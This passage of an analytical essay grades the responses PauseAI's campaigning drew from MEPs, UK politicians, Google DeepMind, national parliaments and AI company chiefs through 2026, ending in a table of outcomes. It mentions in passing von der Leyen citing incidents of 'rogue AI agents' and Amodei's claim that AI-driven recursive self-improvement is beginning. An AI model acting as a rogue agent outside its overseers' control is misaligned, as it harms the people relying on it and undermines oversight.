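PauseAI's article quotes four MEPs. Kolář thanked Fournes for sharing his worries and called AI "a great servant but a terrible master". Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, said a loss of control was a real threat and that "we need to deal with the risk". Victor Negrescu, a Romanian vice-president of the Parliament, thought the EU could still influence how the world governs AI. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, saw political momentum building towards a moratorium.

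PauseAI's headline about catastrophic risks fairly represents Kolář and Benifei, but PauseAI quotes none of the four promising to vote or campaign for a pause. Kolář came closest when he warned that "something terrible might happen" if nobody regulated the pace of development. He also praised AI's potential in medicine and research, so he may have wanted a slower pace rather than a halt.

The MEPs also discussed autonomous weapons and jobs. PauseAI quoted Benifei as saying that the International Monetary Fund expected AI to replace 60 per cent of roles in advanced economies. In fact, the fund had estimated that AI would affect about 60 per cent of jobs there, and that roughly half of those might benefit.

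All the known accounts of the conference come from PauseAI. No recording appears to be public, and none of the MEPs seems to have published a statement about it. The quotations are probably accurate, because an MEP could easily object to an invented one. But politicians tend to be polite at an event hosted by a colleague, and PauseAI chose which remarks to publish.

### What Saskia Bricmont wanted

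PauseAI's accounts of Bricmont's position differ. In its article that week, she said momentum was "gathering towards a moratorium on AI development". In June, da Rui and Fournes wrote that she agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. The summary of their post does not name her but makes the stronger claim that an MEP at the conference agreed with them and "could not act without public support".

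Both accounts could be true. Bricmont could have seen growing interest in a moratorium and still thought it too weak to act on. But each account suited PauseAI's needs. In February it wanted to show that the conference had gone well, and in June it was asking donors to fund efforts to build the public support that Bricmont had supposedly found lacking. The February quotation is better evidence of what she said, because PauseAI published it within days and in her own words. She may have asked for public support in a private conversation, which would explain why the February article left it out.

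Bricmont also said "the wake-up call is coming from CEOs themselves" and proposed working with them on a framework. This is awkward for PauseAI's strategy because it suggests that industry warnings had impressed her at least as much as anything the public had done.

### Benifei and the Code of Practice

Da Rui and Fournes also claim that the conference led Benifei to suggest extending the Code of Practice towards conditional restrictions on development beyond certain capability thresholds. If the EU adopted that idea, it would have a rule resembling a pause, but only for models that reached a threshold.

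The Code already contains a weaker version of Benifei's suggestion. According to the think tank interface, it calls for makers of the most powerful models to define risk thresholds in advance. Companies that sign its safety chapter also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its large-scale risks acceptable. In practice, each company sets its own thresholds and is the first to judge whether it has crossed them. Benifei's suggestion would change much more if regulators set the thresholds, but da Rui and Fournes do not say whether he meant that.

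He was interested in the Code long before the conference. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that he and the Irish MEP Michael McNamara welcomed it as a "first level of protection" when it came out, but worried about how it would work in practice. On 20 February 2026, three days before the conference, he explained the EU's approach to a panel at the India summit, according to Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026). He could still have thought of a limit on development after hearing Russell and Fournes, but PauseAI's article about the conference does not mention the suggestion. That omission is strange if the suggestion was the most important thing an MEP said that day.

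It seems to have had no effect. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026), updated in late July, lists the Code's subjects as transparency, copyright, risk assessment, safety testing, incident reporting and governance, and does not mention a limit on development. Benifei could not have added one, because the Commission oversees the Code and Parliament cannot amend it.

### What Parliament did afterwards

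No later question or amendment by the MEPs who attended has been found. Less than four months after the conference, Parliament voted to give companies more time to comply with the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) records 423 votes for the Omnibus on 16 June, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The result suggests that most MEPs were more worried about burdening companies than about moving too slowly, but it was not a vote against a pause, because the postponed duties would not have limited the training of frontier AI.

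Another vote was closer to PauseAI's aims. MEPs voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, to call for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. They wanted to model the agreement on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU taking a leading role.

The resolution was mainly about AI in elections, lawmaking and public administration. It also said that safeguards should not unduly slow innovation or competitiveness, as Calea Europeană's *Parlamentul European cere reguli mai stricte pentru utilizarea inteligenței artificiale* reports. Such resolutions are not law. The nuclear model is also ambiguous, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their weapons. An AI agreement based on it might stop new countries from building the most powerful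 systems while letting those that already build them continue. Neither news report connects the vote to PauseAI.

In April 2023, before PauseAI existed, 12 MEPs working on the AI Act called for a world summit on AI. They wanted Joe Biden, then the American president, to convene it with Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission. TNW's *EU lawmakers fear AI is moving too fast* reports that the MEPs considered parts of the open letter calling for a six-month pause "unnecessarily alarmist", but agreed that AI needed political attention. PauseAI
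demanded a summit at its first Brussels protest in May.

### The letter to Demis Hassabis

PauseAI received its most specific answer from a company after its British chapter published a letter to Hassabis, signed by 60 UK politicians, on 29 August 2025. The letter came two months after the mock trial outside Google DeepMind and repeated the protesters' accusation that Google had broken its Seoul promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

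PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) made three demands:

1. Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
2. It should publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models.
3. For each model, it should name the government agencies and independent testers involved, and say when they did their tests.

The number of signatories has since grown to 63. They include 14 members of the House of Commons, about 2 per cent of that chamber, and 22 members of the House of Lords. The other 27 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which have little power over AI developers. Still, the signatories come from a range of parties, from the Greens to the Conservative Desmond Swayne, and include a former defence secretary, Des Browne.

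PauseAI volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. The signatures are some of the better evidence that PauseAI's members can get politicians to act, although a letter about an American-owned company's broken promise is easy to sign. It is unclear how many MPs the volunteers contacted, so their success rate could be high or very low.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. A spokesperson told TIME that outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, including the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google, which had earlier avoided questions about the testing, also said that the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March. The company had promised in Seoul to test models before deploying them, with help from independent evaluators as appropriate.

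Google's defence depended on what counts as deployment. Tulsee Doshi, who leads the Gemini product, had said in April that the release was "experimental", that the company had already run safety tests and would publish them when the finished version came out. The case for releasing a model gradually and learning from how people use it is much weaker here, because Google had already offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared this to a carmaker asking the public to report when the brakes failed.

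Google could also argue that competitors had published as little or less about some of their models. Nolan (2025) notes in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI chose not to publish one for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. TIME reported that xAI had published nothing on Grok 4. Joseph Miller said PauseAI UK had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

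Da Rui and Fournes say that a couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. They call the timing notable but do not quite claim credit. The letter may have helped, since it embarrassed Google on this point. However, Fortune (2025) had reported in April that Google gave the institute earlier generations of Gemini for evaluation, so Google may have returned to its usual practice. It is not known to have accepted any of the letter's three demands as a standing policy.

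### National politicians

In October 2025, PauseAI showed Michaël Trazzi's documentary about SB 1047 in the Houses of Parliament. SB 1047 was a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed after heavy lobbying. PauseAI reported that MPs attended but did not say how many. Before the film, Miller spoke about what British campaigners could learn from the bill's defeat.

Peter Kyle, later the UK technology secretary, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. TIME reported that by February 2025 the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI as it tried to align itself with the Trump administration. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI.

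ControlAI has made more progress with British politicians than PauseAI has. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 of them support its campaign on superintelligence, about twice as many as signed the letter to Hassabis. On 8 September the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain and make the government seek an international ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's head, Miotti, calls it the first such bill in the world. It has cross-party support, but bills without the government's backing rarely become law. There is no sign that PauseAI's protests prompted the bill.

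In Germany, PauseAI's chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag on existential risk, according to da Rui and Fournes. That is about 6 per cent of the chamber, a much larger share than attended the conference in Brussels. The chapter also persuaded 152 professors to sign a statement urging the government to support red lines for AI. Da Rui and Fournes list the press coverage it received, but they mention no reply from the government and no change in how any briefed member voted.

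The French chapter asked candidates in the 2026 municipal elections to make AI safety pledges. Da Rui and Fournes report that this attracted national press coverage, but do not say how many candidates made pledges or how many of them won. A mayor can influence how a town hall uses AI and perhaps where a company builds a data centre, but cannot stop the company from training a model. The campaign may be more useful for finding sympathetic politicians early in their careers.

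PauseAI's protests in The Hague in 2023 and Amsterdam in 2025 both targeted the Dutch government. PauseAI lists pages about both protests, but none about a reply from a Dutch minister, an official or ASML. One of them may have replied privately, but PauseAI would have had good reason to publicise a reply.

### Why governments have not agreed to a pause

Many governments want investment from AI companies. Philip Hunt, a Labour peer who wants Britain to lead negotiations on a moratorium, complained before the India summit that countries "desperately compete" for it. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he argues that they should put safety first. But a country that turned down a data centre would immediately lose jobs and tax revenue, while the company could train the same model elsewhere.

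Even supporters of strict rules often want investment too. One backer of ControlAI's campaign told Fortune that success would mean serious investment in Britain's AI capabilities, as well as formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. In its resolution, Parliament likewise asked the EU to "scale up European technology".

Dangerous models can make governments keener to build their own. In 2026 the cyber security capabilities of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, alarmed MEPs. Agence Europe reported that the Danish social democrat Christel Schaldemose asked whether the EU had the money and skills to develop models to protect itself. On 14 July Anthropic answered questions from Parliament's internal market committee. White, writing for IAPP, describes the hearing as partly about safety and partly about how far Europe should depend on models to which the United States controls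 access. That dependence is a serious objection to a pause in Europe alone, which could make the EU rely more on foreign AI without making anyone safer.

PauseAI wants a treaty, but the American government opposes one, as Kratsios made clear at the India summit. Trump went further at the United Nations in September, saying his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He compared AI's importance favourably with the Industrial Revolution's and did not want to hold back its growth. The article suggests that he did not know the technical meaning of superintelligence, since he was also proposing "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI.

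US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Miotti, Vice-President J.D. Vance told companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein. Neither is likely to lead to a treaty while Trump is president.

### The company chiefs' call to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, supported him, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in.

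Amodei argued that progress in AI itself made it necessary to slow down. In his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". Barten and Meindertsma had feared this in 2023. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei proposed placing external evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, although neither promise would stop a training run.

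Miotti offers a different explanation, writing that the chiefs "seized the moment" after Jacob Coxon's resignation and the public outcry that followed. He has an interest in presenting the calls as opportunistic, because he wants a ban and thinks a slower race would still end in superintelligence. But the timing fits his account, since Amodei published his essay within days of Coxon's warning.

PauseAI also protested that week, so its protests could have influenced the company chiefs' statements. But the protests and the statements probably had a common cause. The break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's warning brought PauseAI hundreds of volunteers and also gave company chiefs a reason to speak. Anthropic also had a legal reason to discuss the danger openly, because companies that seek investment can face lawsuits if they hide serious risks. In the autumn it told investors that advanced AI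 could pose "existential risks to humanity", Formosa Deportiva reported. No interview or internal message has so far shown that the protests influenced the chiefs.

The chiefs clearly influenced at least one politician, von der Leyen. On 16 September she told the European Parliament that they were saying it was time to slow down. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. She also cited recent incidents involving rogue AI agents, promised to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing and verification, and said she would invite the main AI companies to talks. Reuters described this as support for a pause, but it quoted her endorsing only a slowdown.

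### Grading the responses

In the table below, access means that politicians listened to PauseAI or attended its event, and sympathy means that they publicly supported some of what it wants. A formal commitment is a specific promise that others could check. A changed rule must bind companies or governments. The last column covers whether PauseAI's campaigning helped cause the response.

| Response | Grade | PauseAI's likely influence |
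|---|---|---|
| MEPs at the Brussels conference, February 2026 | Access and sympathy | Direct: PauseAI organised the event |
| Benifei's suggestion on the Code of Practice | Sympathy | Possible, but only PauseAI reports it |
| UK politicians' letter to Hassabis, August 2025 | Sympathy | Direct: PauseAI wrote the letter and volunteers emailed MPs |
| Google DeepMind's reply | Partial disclosure, no new commitment | Probable, together with TIME's questions |
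| Early access to Gemini 3 Pro for the UK AI Security Institute | Changed practice, not a rule | Possible, but Google had shared earlier models |
| Screening in the UK Parliament, October 2025 | Access | Direct |
| Briefings of Bundestag members | Access | Direct |
| French municipal candidates' pledges, 2026 | Formal commitment, by people with no power over AI training | Direct |
| Dutch government and ASML | No known response | None known |
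| Sobel's bill, September 2026 | Sympathy, in the form of a proposed law | None known |
| Amodei's and Altman's promises on outside evaluators, September 2026 | Formal commitment, but not to a pause | None known |
| Von der Leyen's speech, September 2026 | Sympathy | None known: she cited company chiefs and rogue agents |
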